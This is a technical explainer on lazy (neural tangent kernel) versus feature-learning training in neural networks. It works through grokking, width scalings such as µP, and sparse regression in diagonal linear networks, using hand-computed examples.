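# Lazy and feature-learning training in neural networks, and whether compact algorithms need features to change

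## Background: fixed features, changing features and compact algorithms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a pair of numbers to add, passes it through layers of simple units, and returns an output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them using a set of examples that come with the right answers. The loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the direction in which a small change of the weights lowers the loss fastest and takes a step that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The aim is generalization, which Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe as accurate prediction on new data from the same source. A low loss on the training examples is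 weak evidence of this, since a large network can fit each example separately. Researchers therefore estimate generalization by holding some examples back and measuring the loss on those, which is called the test loss.

A network's features are the intermediate quantities that its units compute from the input and that the network combines to make its prediction. They start as random functions of the input because the initial weights are random. In the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, the network keeps its features almost unchanged during training and fits the data by combining them well. In the feature-learning or rich regime, the features change substantially to suit the task. Training in either regime can bring the training loss close to zero. Which regime occurs depends on the size of the initial weights, the scale of the output, the width of the network (the number of units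 in a hidden layer) and the learning rate. Whether a network must change its features to arrive at a compact, general algorithm remains an open question.

### Rules, tables and heuristics

Suppose a network has to add two numbers on a clock with 97 hours, so that 90 + 10 gives 3. One compact algorithm is to add the numbers and subtract 97 if the sum is 97 or more. This short rule gives the right answer for every input. A stored table also gives right answers, but it needs 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, and a network that has stored only half of them can't use them to look up the other half.

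Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic without either recalling stored answers or applying a general rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four open models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They located the circuit, meaning the smallest set of connected components that carries out the computation, by swapping internal activations between prompts and noting which swaps changed the answer. In Llama3-8B, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. About 200 units per layer in the circuit's middle and late layers were enough to keep the answers right, and the team could match 91% of these units to a simple numerical pattern. One unit, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. When enough units with overlapping patterns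 respond, 158 gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic covers many problems, but the bag doesn't contain the rule for subtraction.

Accuracy on a modest test set may not distinguish these three, so researchers look inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the features, circuits and algorithms in a trained network, but it can find a circuit only if training produced one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) therefore lists an account of how mechanisms develop during training among the things that interpretability needs from theory.

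The precondition looks least likely to hold in the lazy regime. The hidden units of a lazy network compute nearly what they computed at random initialization, and what the network has learned is spread over very many tiny weight changes, so inspecting the units mostly shows their random initialization. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports an example from a task where the network must judge whether two symbols are the same. Feature-learning networks develop pairs of weight vectors that point in the same or opposite directions, and this structure represents the concept of sameness. Lazy networks cannot form this structure and instead rely on statistical associations, which need a lot of training data and are sensitive to the input dimension.

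This is only a reason for suspicion, because a combination of random features might still reproduce a rule's outputs on every input. The mathematics for determining whether it does is unusually clean.

### The linear approximation and its kernel

Write w for the full list of weights, w₀ for their initial values and f(w, x) for the output on input x. Seen from close enough, a smooth curve looks like a straight line. So while the weights stay near where they began,

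f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how fast the output at x changes with each weight, and the dot means to multiply matching entries and add the results. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) defines a network as lazy for as long as this approximate formula holds.

The formula is linear in the weights but can be arbitrarily nonlinear in x. Take a network with one weight, f(w, x) = sin(wx). Its approximation is sin(w₀x) + x·cos(w₀x)·(w − w₀). This oscillates as x varies but is a straight line in w, so doubling the change in the weight doubles the change in the output. A linearized network can therefore fit complicated functions of its input, but training cannot change the functions it combines to do so. These functions are the entries of ∇f(w₀, x), which the random initialization fixes, and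 training only chooses how much of each to add. They are the features of the linearized network, and this is the exact meaning of "fixed features".

Now let the network take one gradient step on a single training example x′ with right answer y′, using half the squared error as the loss. The step changes the weights by the learning rate times (y′ − f(x′)) times ∇f(w₀, x′). Put that into the approximation, and the output at some other input x moves by the learning rate times (y′ − f(x′)) times

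K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave this quantity its name, usually shortened to NTK. It measures how similar two inputs are. When K(x, x′) is large, a correction made at x′ carries over to x. In the lazy regime the initial NTK governs the whole of training, so the architecture and the random initial weights determine which inputs count as similar before the network sees any data. Jacot and colleagues proved that this holds exactly for infinitely wide networks under one way of scaling the weights.

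Since every step adds multiples of the gradients at the training inputs, the network after any number of steps has the form

f(x) = f(w₀, x) + c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ).

A predictor like this is a kernel machine. It compares a new input with each training input and takes a weighted sum of the kernel values. If training minimizes the squared error in small steps until it converges, the coefficients make the predictor fit all n training examples exactly, provided the kernel matrix for those examples is invertible. This procedure is kernel regression.

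Fixed features can produce a compact algorithm when the algorithm is already a simple combination of them. The more interesting tasks are those where it is not. For example, if the only feature is x itself and the task is to double a number, kernel regression learns the exact rule from a single nonzero example. It does so even though its formula looks more like a table with interpolation than a rule, because each prediction refers back to the whole training set.

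How far a task is from that favorable case depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions. A function φ is an eigenfunction of K if averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over the inputs x′ gives λφ(x), where the constant λ is its eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues showed that the part of the error along φ shrinks in training as exp(−λt), independently of the other parts. For a very wide network and a batch of 512 handwritten digits, they computed the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction was almost constant, so such a network gets the average answer right about forty times faster than it learns anything that separates one digit from another.

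The same ordering determines how many examples a kernel needs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the typical test error and found that, with noise-free data, the kernel learns the components of the target with large eigenvalues from fewer examples. One can therefore predict whether a kernel suits a task by splitting the target function into eigenfunctions and measuring what share of it lies in the top few. This share is the alignment between kernel and task. Canatar and colleagues compared two tasks for the same NTK, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same in both, but more of the first target lay in the leading eigenfunctions, and its test error fell faster as examples were added. The kernel cannot express components with an eigenvalue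 of zero, and these act like noise when it learns the rest.

The usual complaint against fixed features is thus that a badly aligned kernel may learn the right function only after seeing far more examples than a feature-learning network would use. But a finite task like the 97-hour clock has only 9,409 examples, so a method that needs nearly all of them has in effect been given the full table of answers.

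### Two weights, worked by hand

A network with two weights is enough to show both regimes. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a small linear model exactly, and with a single input it becomes

f(x) = a·b·x.

Both weights start at the same value s, and the task is to raise the slope of this line by 1. The gradient has two entries, bx for the weight a and ax for the weight b, so the kernel is K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)·x·x′. Kunin and colleagues show that when both weights share a learning rate and the steps are very small, training never changes a² − b². The weights therefore stay equal, and because the slope has to go from s² to s² + 1, each must end at √(s² + 1).

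| | Start at s = 10 | Start at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, before and after | 100 → 101 | 0.01 → 1.01 |
| Each weight, before and after | 10 → 10.05 | 0.1 → 1.005 |
| Growth of each weight | 0.5% | tenfold |
| Kernel factor a² + b², before and after | 200 → 202 | 0.02 → 2.02 |
| Growth of the kernel | 1% | about a hundredfold |

The network that starts with large weights is lazy and the one that starts with small weights is not, although both have the same architecture and both must raise their slope by 1. The linear approximation predicts that moving each weight by 1/(2s) raises the slope by exactly 1, but it leaves out the product of the two movements, 1/(4s²). This product is only 0.0025 at s = 10, but it is 25 at s = 0.1, where moving each weight from 0.1 to 5.1 as the approximation suggests gives a slope of about 26 instead of the intended 1.01.

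The speed of learning differs too. With one training example at x = 1, the slope grows at a rate of (a² + b²) times the remaining error. From the large start, that factor barely changes, so the error decays exponentially. From the small start, the slope grows at a rate of only 0.02 at first, reaches a rate of about 0.5 halfway, and then slows as the error shrinks, so a plot of the slope over time is S-shaped.

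Multiplying the output by a large constant α, the output scale, also makes training lazier, because the weights need to change less. When αs² is large, the relative change of each weight is about 1/(2αs²), so a network starting at s = 0.1 with α = 10,000 is exactly as lazy as one starting at s = 10 with no multiplier. (The kernel grows by a factor of α², so the learning rate has to shrink by the same factor to keep training at the same speed.) In a wider network, where many such pairs of weights add up to the output, each pair supplies only a small part of the required change. Whether the pair then hardly moves depends on how small its weights were at the start.

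The example is too simple to show a benefit from feature learning, because both networks end with a good straight line. The kernel in the second column grew a hundredfold, but it still compares inputs by the product x·x′. When x has several components, training can change more than the kernel's size. The model becomes f(x) = a·(w·x), where w is now a list of weights, one for each component, and the kernel becomes a²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′). In the second term, two inputs count as similar when they agree along the direction w. As training turns w toward the direction on which the target depends, the kernel becomes better aligned with the target, which can reduce the number of training examples needed.

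Definitions of the regimes differ on this point, so a report that a network "learned features" means little without knowing what was measured. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) calls learning lazy when the NTK is constant and rich when it is not, which makes the small start rich. Kunin and colleagues treat the regimes as ends of a spectrum and measure position on it by a distance between kernels that ignores their overall size. That distance is zero for the one-input network. Simon and colleagues report that the definition of feature learning is still much debated, with agreement only that, at a minimum, the hidden activations on a given input must change. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) questions even the link between laziness and frozen features, proposing a notion of features that do evolve in infinitely wide lazy networks.

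### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) to fill in missing entries in small tables of arithmetic, with every number presented as an abstract symbol. For division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to catch up. Generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data is called grokking. It took longer with less data. For one table, when the training share was near 25–30%, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. On some tables the networks never generalized. For example, on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 they only memorized the training data, even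 when it included 95% of the entries.

In grokking, a network appears to switch from memorizing its training examples to using a rule, and Kumar and colleagues proposed that this reflects a transition from lazy to feature-learning training. On their account, the network first fits the data roughly as kernel regression with its initial NTK would. If that kernel is poorly aligned with the task, the network fits the training examples but generalizes badly. Later the weights move far enough that the linear approximation no longer holds, the features adapt, and the test loss falls. The delay requires a network that starts out lazy, a misaligned initial kernel, and a training set large enough to make generalization possible but too small to produce it immediately. The hypothesis has experimental support, but it also has critics. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), for example, find in *Explaining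 Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that features in transformers change continuously throughout training.

If the hypothesis is right, the delay in grokking comes from features that change late. A network whose features changed from the first step would find the same rule without the delay, so the absence of grokking does not rule out feature learning.

For any particular task, we need to know whether fixed features can solve it and from how many examples, what had to change inside the networks that succeeded, and what effect initialization and width had. These questions need separate answers, because a network may well change its features even on a task that its initial random features could have solved.

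## A very wide network under two scalings

Whether a wide neural network is lazy depends on how it is set up, so the common claim that wide networks are lazy is only sometimes true. In the simplest case, the lazy and feature-learning setups differ only in a constant that multiplies the output and a matching learning rate.

Suppose a network takes a single number x as input and has N hidden units. Unit i has an input weight wᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, and contributes aᵢ·φ(wᵢx), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. The weights start as independent random numbers of typical size 1. The output is the sum of these contributions, multiplied by either 1/√N or 1/N.

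Before training, the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. A sum of 10,000 random numbers of size 1 is typically about √10,000 = 100, so the output starts at about 1 with the factor 1/√N and at about 0.01 with the factor 1/N. But gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, so the changes add up. If each weight moves by d, the sum changes by about N·d. To change the output by 1, each weight needs to move by about 1/√N = 0.01 with the factor 1/√N, and by about 1, which is as large as the weights themselves, with the factor 1/N.

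The kernel depends on the weights through an average. With the factor 1/√N, multiplying the output gradients at two inputs x and z gives

K(x, z) = average over units of [φ(wᵢx)φ(wᵢz) + aᵢ²·φ′(wᵢx)φ′(wᵢz)·xz],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If every weight moves by about 0.01, this average can change by about 1% at most, and usually by much less, because the terms of some units grow while those of others shrink. As N increases, the change goes to zero and the kernel freezes. With the factor 1/N, the kernel is N times smaller, and the learning rate has to be N times larger to train at the same speed. The product of learning rate and kernel starts out as the same average, but now each term changes by an amount of order one, and so does the average.

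| At N = 10,000 | Output × 1/√N | Output × 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Initial output | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Gradient for one weight | about 0.01 | about 0.0001 |
| Learning rate | about 1 | about 10,000 |
| Movement of each weight | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| Relative change of the kernel | 0.01 or less | order one |

### What the NTK theorem states

Jacot and colleagues proved their theorem for the 1/√N scaling. They considered a fully connected network of any fixed depth, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. All weights start as independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and each unit divides its weighted sum of inputs by the square root of the previous layer's width.

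At initialization, if the slope of the activation function is bounded, the random NTK converges in probability to a fixed kernel as the hidden widths go to infinity. This kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. In the two-layer network above, this follows from the law of large numbers, because the kernel is an average over random units and approaches its expected value as the number of units grows.

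The other part concerns training on a finite dataset in infinitely small steps, with an activation function that also has a bounded second derivative. If the accumulated error signal over a stretch of training stays bounded as the width grows, then the kernel throughout that stretch converges to the same fixed kernel as at initialization. With squared error, this condition always holds because the error only shrinks.

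The theorem describes a limit and does not give the width a network needs to come close to it. It also assumes the division by the square root of the width. Jacot and colleagues pointed out that in wide layers this division greatly reduces the influence of the connection weights during training. In their experiments they compensated with a learning rate of 1.0, which they likened to training an ordinary network of width 100 at 0.01.

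Lazy training updates all of a network's layers, even though the kernel is frozen and each hidden unit barely changes. This is because the first term in the formula for K above comes from the output weights and the second from the input weights, and both stay nonzero in the limit.

### Laziness comes from scale

Width is only one way to produce this behavior. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, asked what a single small gradient step does to the loss and to the gradients of the output. Training is lazy when the loss falls by a much larger fraction than the gradients change. For squared error, this is guaranteed when

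(distance from initial output to target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1. Slope and curvature are the sizes of the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

We can test the ratio on the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x from the previous section. At x = 1, with both weights starting at s, the distance is 1, the curvature is 1 and the squared slope is 2s², so the ratio is 1/(2s²). This is 0.005 for the lazy start at s = 10 and 50 for the start at s = 0.1. The network has only one hidden unit, so its laziness cannot come from width.

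Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so the ratio falls as 1/α as long as the initial output does not grow too. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the initial output is zero, then over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the output stays within order 1/α of the linear approximation. The proof assumes that the model and the loss are smooth, but not that the model is a neural network.

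For a two-layer network whose output is multiplied by a factor c, Chizat and colleagues showed that the ratio is on average at most of order 1/√N + 1/(N·c). With N = 10,000 and c = 1/√N, this bound is 0.01 + 0.01. With c = 1/N, it is 0.01 + 1, and the second term stays at 1 however wide the network becomes. If c shrinks more slowly than 1/N, training becomes lazy once the network is wide enough. A small ratio is sufficient for lazy training but not shown to be necessary, so a large ratio does not prove that the features change.

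They also varied the scale of the initial weights directly, training a two-layer network to imitate a target network with three hidden units. With two-dimensional inputs and small initial weights, the units turned toward the three directions of the target. When the initial weights were large, the network fit the data while its weights hardly moved. With 100-dimensional inputs, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it leveled off at exactly the error of the linearized model.

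### The mean-field limit

With the factor 1/N, the output is the average of the units' contributions. In a very wide network, the output depends on how the pairs (a, w) are distributed across the units, and no single unit matters. Training changes the pairs and therefore their distribution, and each unit is affected by the others only through their average. Physicists call this kind of description a mean field. In the limit of infinite width, the output starts at exactly zero and follows the same path whatever random initial weights are drawn.

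*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) derives this limit for gradient descent with ordinary finite steps. For a linear network, where φ(z) = z, four numbers describe the limit. A unit that starts with output weight a and input weight w later has output weight A·a + B·w and input weight C·a + D·w, with the same A, B, C and D for every unit. The network computes (AC + BD)·x, and training starts from A = D = 1 and B = C = 0. The infinitely wide network therefore behaves exactly like a network with two hidden units.

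Suppose this network has to learn a slope of 1 from a single example at x = 1, in very small steps. Solving the equations gives A = D ≈ 1.10 and B = C ≈ 0.46 at the end of training, so each output weight now includes almost half of its unit's initial input weight. The average of a² + w², which sets the size of the kernel in this network, rises from 2 to 2.83. With the factor 1/√N and 10,000 units, B and C only have to reach about 0.005 to raise the slope by 1, and the average changes by roughly one part in 10,000.

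### Which wide networks are lazy

A parametrization is a rule for how the initial weights, the constant multipliers and the learning rates scale with width. Yang and Hu classified the parametrizations in which each of these is a power of the width N. They excluded those where activations or outputs grow without bound as the network widens, and those where the output never changes. Every remaining parametrization has an infinite-width limit in which either the activations of the last hidden layer change by an amount of order one or the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

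This result is substantive because Yang and Hu defined the kernel regime by how the output evolves, without mentioning features. It also rules out intermediate limits, such as one that follows the linear approximation plus a quadratic correction. Yang and Hu proved it for tanh and a smooth version of the ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), and for a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. The result fails for a linear two-layer network in which only the first layer trains, because that network's features change while its kernel stays fixed. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to any architecture and to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

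The standard parametrization, the usual default in software libraries, leads to lazy training. It has no factor in front of the output and gives the output weights an initial size of about 1/√N. In a linear two-layer network, one gradient step adds a multiple of each input weight to the matching output weight, so the output gains a multiple of the sum of the squared input weights, which is about N. If the learning rate does not shrink with width, the output therefore grows without bound as N increases. Yang and Hu showed that the learning rate has to fall as 1/N, and that with this scaling the infinitely wide network is lazy.

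The common claim that wider networks are lazier therefore depends on the parametrization. Widening a network makes it lazier in the NTK parametrization, and in the standard one if the learning rate shrinks enough to keep training stable, but not in the mean-field parametrization. The parametrization alone does not determine whether a single network of a given width is lazy, because one can choose the constants so that two parametrizations agree at that width and differ only when the width changes. Even with mean-field scaling, multiplying the output by a large constant makes the network lazy.

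At finite width, there is a continuum between the two scalings, which Karkada (2024) derived from a three-layer linear network in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*. The factor N^(−3/4), halfway between 1/√N and 1/N in exponent, is 0.001 at N = 10,000. With a suitable learning rate, each activation then moves by about 0.1, and the linear approximation misses about 1% of the change in output. This network is lazy in the infinite-width limit, but at 10,000 units its features move noticeably. Karkada warned that experiments that vary the width while keeping α fixed unintentionally change the regime too.

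The choice of scaling matters most when a network should reuse what it has learned. In the kernel limit, pretraining leaves the last layer's features essentially at their random initial values. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from text. The vectors for US cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but feature-learning networks separated the cities from the states. On word analogies, the infinitely wide feature-learning network outperformed both the kernel and finite-width networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider.

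### µP, layer by layer

Yang and Hu showed that in a network with several hidden layers, dividing the standard network's output by √N, with a learning rate that does not depend on the width, lets the later hidden layers learn features, but the first layer's activations still change by only about 1/N. They therefore adjusted each kind of layer separately and called the result the maximal update parametrization, or µP. Among the parametrizations they considered, µP is the only stable one in which every layer's update affects the network as strongly as it can and the initial output weights are large enough to pass changes in the features on to the output.

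*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules in a convenient form and adds rules for Adam, a widely used adaptive optimizer. In the table, d is the input dimension, and the entries show only how each quantity scales with width, omitting tunable constants.

| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, standard | 1/d | 1/N | 1/N |
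| Initial variance, µP | 1/d | 1/N | 1/N² |
| Learning rate for gradient descent, standard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate for gradient descent, µP | N | 1 | 1/N |
| Learning rate for Adam, µP | 1 | 1/N | 1/N |

One step of gradient descent at N = 10,000 shows why. The output weights start at about 1/N = 0.0001. Their gradients are the activations, which have size 1, so a learning rate of 1/N moves them by about 0.0001, which is comparable to their initial size. The gradient of an input weight is only about 1/N because it passes through the small output weights. The input weight's learning rate of N offsets this, so the weight moves by an amount of order one.

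A hidden weight also has a gradient of about 1/N, and its learning rate is 1, so it moves by about 0.0001. Since it started at 1/√N = 0.01, this is a change of just 1%. But each hidden unit adds up 10,000 such changes, all coordinated with the incoming activations, and its own activation changes by an amount of order one. In a deep network, then, small relative movements of individual weights are no proof of laziness, and one has to look at the activations or the kernel. (Adam takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the size of the gradient, so its learning rates in the table are simply these movements.)

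With a single hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the 1/N scaling. Developers mainly use µP for language models, where they can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

### Finite networks compared with their limits

*Tensor Programs V* compares µP with the standard parametrization, which does not follow these rules, on a network with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between width 256 and width 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten in the standard parametrization but stayed nearly the same in µP.

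Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, asked how wide a µP network has to be before further widening stops making a difference. They mostly trained on fresh data and took the widest network they could train as a stand-in for the infinite one. The answer depended on the task:

- On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, networks of width 128 already followed nearly the same loss curve as wider ones for a full pass through the data.
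- On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a width of about 512 was close to sufficient for four passes.
- On Wikitext-103, a body of Wikipedia text, transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for a single pass.

Wide networks had similar losses and gave similar outputs on individual test examples. The similarities between inputs in their hidden layers also followed much the same pattern. This makes the infinite-width feature-learning limit a plausible model of real networks, at least early in training.

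The kernel limit predicted the behavior of networks at the same widths less well. Vyas and colleagues set up convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 so that the NTK and mean-field versions behaved identically at width 128, then widened both. As the NTK versions widened, they trained more slowly, had higher test error, and developed kernels less aligned with the task. The mean-field versions trained slightly faster as they widened and approached their limit at smaller widths.

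On harder tasks, narrow µP networks fell behind wide ones as training went on. Part of the gap comes from random variation in the initial weights, and averaging the outputs of many networks can remove that part. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2022) had studied networks fitting polynomials and attributed their worse generalization to the variation this causes in the final kernel. In the larger experiments of Vyas and colleagues, however, an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. To find out why, Vyas and colleagues examined the kernels of lazy networks learning a simple polynomial and of trained image networks. The eigenvalues hardly depended on width, but the kernels of narrower networks were less aligned with the target.

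Repeated data weakened the agreement further. When the networks trained on the same 200,000 images many times, their test losses converged as width grew, but their training losses did not, even at the largest widths. On a smaller set with half the labels wrong, some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wide ones. Grokking experiments repeat a small dataset thousands of times, so the consistency found with fresh data may not carry over to them. Width can also have effects specific to a task. In sparse parity, a wider network is more likely to start with some units that suit the task, and in modular addition, the gradient that reshapes the features can vanish in very wide networks.

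Ordinary networks in the standard parametrization are harder to classify as lazy or feature-learning. Karkada found that a convolutional network with default settings diverged at large widths, as the theory predicts, but trained stably at moderate widths and learning rates. He suggested that in the stable case it may behave much like a µP network. A network can thus have a lazy or unstable limit and still learn features at the widths people use.

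Lazy training long appealed to theorists because it came with a guarantee that gradient descent would fit the training data. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) gives such a guarantee without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. It adds random noise and a penalty on large weights to training, and shows that the kernel then stays well-conditioned (its smallest eigenvalue on the training data does not get too close to zero). The kernel can still change, and the output gradients did change in the paper's experiments. The proof covers both the standard and the NTK parametrization, but it requires the width to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training examples.

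### Depth and large learning rates

Depth makes the regime more sensitive to the initialization scale. In a network with ReLU activations and no additive constants, doubling all the weights makes each layer double the signal again. Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying the initial weights of such a network by λ has the same effect as multiplying α by λ to the power of the number of layers. Doubling the weights is therefore like multiplying α by 4 in a two-layer network and by 64 in a six-layer network.

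A deep network can also learn features in only some of its layers. Yang and Hu showed that if one layer learns features in the infinite-width limit, all later hidden layers do too, while earlier layers can keep their initial features. Measuring only the last hidden layer can therefore miss that the first layers still compute random features.

A large learning rate can end laziness even with the factor 1/√N. Return to the linear two-layer network with 10,000 units, and let it learn the output 0 at x = 1, starting from an output of f = 1. The kernel at this input is K, the average of a² + w², which starts at 2. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the two quantities exactly as follows:

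f becomes f·(1 − ηK + η²f²/N)

K becomes K − (ηf²/N)·(4 − ηK)

In an infinitely wide network the terms with N vanish and K stays at 2. At η = 0.25, the finite network behaves almost the same way. Its error halves with each step, and K falls by less than 0.01% in total. At η = 1.5, the error doubles with each step and alternates in sign. The infinite network would diverge, but in the finite one f²/N soon stops being negligible. The output is about −57 after seven steps. After nine steps K has dropped from 2 to 0.2, and the error then shrinks steadily. Because the error first grows exponentially, a network a hundred times wider needs only three or four more steps to reach this point. Yang and Hu mention an earlier toy model that recovers from divergence in a similar way, in a time that grows with the logarithm of the width. Their classification does not exclude this behavior, since it covers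 only training for a fixed number of steps as the width grows.

With a single input, the escape changes only the size of the kernel, so the example doesn't show whether large learning rates also align the kernel with the task. Vyas and colleagues found that in µP networks trained at large learning rates, even the jagged fluctuations of the loss matched across widths early in training. In the standard parametrization, the loss exploded at different times for different widths, and some networks never converged.

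## Sparse linear regression: initialization size selects the solution

When there are fewer training examples than input variables, infinitely many linear rules fit every example, and the training procedure determines which one the model learns. If the right answer depends on only a few variables, the compact rule is the one that gives every other variable a coefficient of zero. Statisticians call the search for this rule sparse regression.

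The diagonal linear network is the simplest model for which one can calculate what both regimes do with this task. It predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, as ordinary linear regression does, but it builds each coefficient from two weights:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) started all the weights at the same size s, so that every coefficient begins at zero, and trained on squared error with gradient flow (gradient descent in infinitely small steps). With a = u + v and b = u − v, each coefficient u² − v² is the product a·b, so the model is the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x repeated once per variable. As in that network, a² − b² stays constant. This difference equals 4uv, so each product uᵢvᵢ stays at its initial value, s².

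The kernel K(x, x′) is the sum of 4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)·xᵢx′ᵢ over the variables. The factor 4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) starts at 8s² for every variable and, because uᵢvᵢ is constant, later equals 4√(βᵢ² + 4s⁴). If s² is much larger than the coefficients, the factors hardly change and training is lazy. If s² is much smaller, each factor ends up at about 4|βᵢ|, so the kernel depends mostly on the variables that the network uses. The model's feature learning is limited to reweighting variables in this way, and it can't combine them into new features.

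### One equation, two solutions

Suppose a regression has two variables and a single training example, x = (1, 2), with the answer 2. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit it. Of these, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, while (0, 1) has the smallest sum of absolute values, |0| + |1| = 1, and uses only one variable.

When the weights start large, training ends at (0.4, 0.8). With a frozen kernel, the coefficients move from zero in the direction of the training example, so β₂ is always twice β₁.

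From small weights, each u grows exponentially, and the logarithm of u₂ rises twice as fast as that of u₁ because x₂ is twice as large as x₁. If both start at 0.01, u₁ has grown only tenfold to 0.1 by the time u₂ has grown a hundredfold to 1. Squaring these gives coefficients of about 0.01 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. In general, the coefficients are 2s²·sinh(θ) for x₁ and 2s²·sinh(2θ) for x₂, where sinh(θ) = (e^θ − e^(−θ))/2 and θ is the value that fits the example.

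| Starting size s | Final (β₁, β₂) | Kernel factor of each variable at the start | Kernel factors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) | 800 | 800 and 800 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 8 | 8.2 and 8.6 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.08 | 0.39 and 3.8 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.0008 | 0.04 and 4.0 |

Woodworth and colleagues found the function that covers all these cases. If gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the solution that minimizes

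Q(β) = s²·[q(β₁/s²) + q(β₂/s²) + …], where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

and arcsinh is the inverse of sinh. For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so from large weights Q is proportional to the squared norm. For large z, q(z) is roughly |z|·log|z|, and each term of Q becomes roughly |βᵢ|·(log(1/s²) + log|βᵢ|). As s shrinks, the part with log(1/s²) dominates and Q approaches a multiple of the absolute norm, but only at the slow pace of a logarithm. Moderately large weights are therefore enough to get close to the smallest squared norm, while the guarantee for the absolute norm asks for weights that are exponentially small in the number of variables. Woodworth and colleagues showed that a third layer removes this asymmetry. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the small-weight limit to a broader class of diagonal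 networks, which minimize a modified absolute norm.

### How many examples each solution needs

If only r of d variables matter and all variables are independent and normally distributed, the solution with the smallest L1 norm needs on the order of r·log d examples to generalize, while the one with the smallest L2 norm needs on the order of d. The minimum-L2 solution is a linear combination of the training examples, and the span of N random examples captures on average a fraction N/d of the squared length of the true coefficient vector. With 100 examples and 10,000 variables, that is 1%, so the lazy network, which finds this solution, fits its training data perfectly but does hardly better on new data than always predicting zero.

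Its kernel is badly aligned with the task because it treats all variables alike. A different set of fixed features could do well. In the example above, if the second variable's weights start ten times as large as the first's, lazy training ends at about (0.005, 0.998). But choosing those starting weights requires already knowing which variable matters. Small starting weights make this knowledge unnecessary, because their relative sizes stop affecting the solution as s goes to zero.

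The training regime depends on the initial size of the weights rather than the size of the coefficients they produce. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that, for the product form, the sum of a unit's two squared weights controls the regime. A unit whose product starts near zero can therefore still be lazy if one of its weights is large.

Training takes longer when the weights start small, because the network starts close to a saddle point where all weights are zero. The gradient there is zero, although the loss can still fall in some directions. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the exact learning curve for the product form with two equal small weights. A coefficient with target 1, on a variable with variance 1, gets halfway to its target after 4.6 units of time (steps times learning rate) if its weights start at 0.01. Starting them a hundred times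 smaller, at 0.0001, only doubles this to 9.2 units. An ordinary linear model takes 0.7 units.

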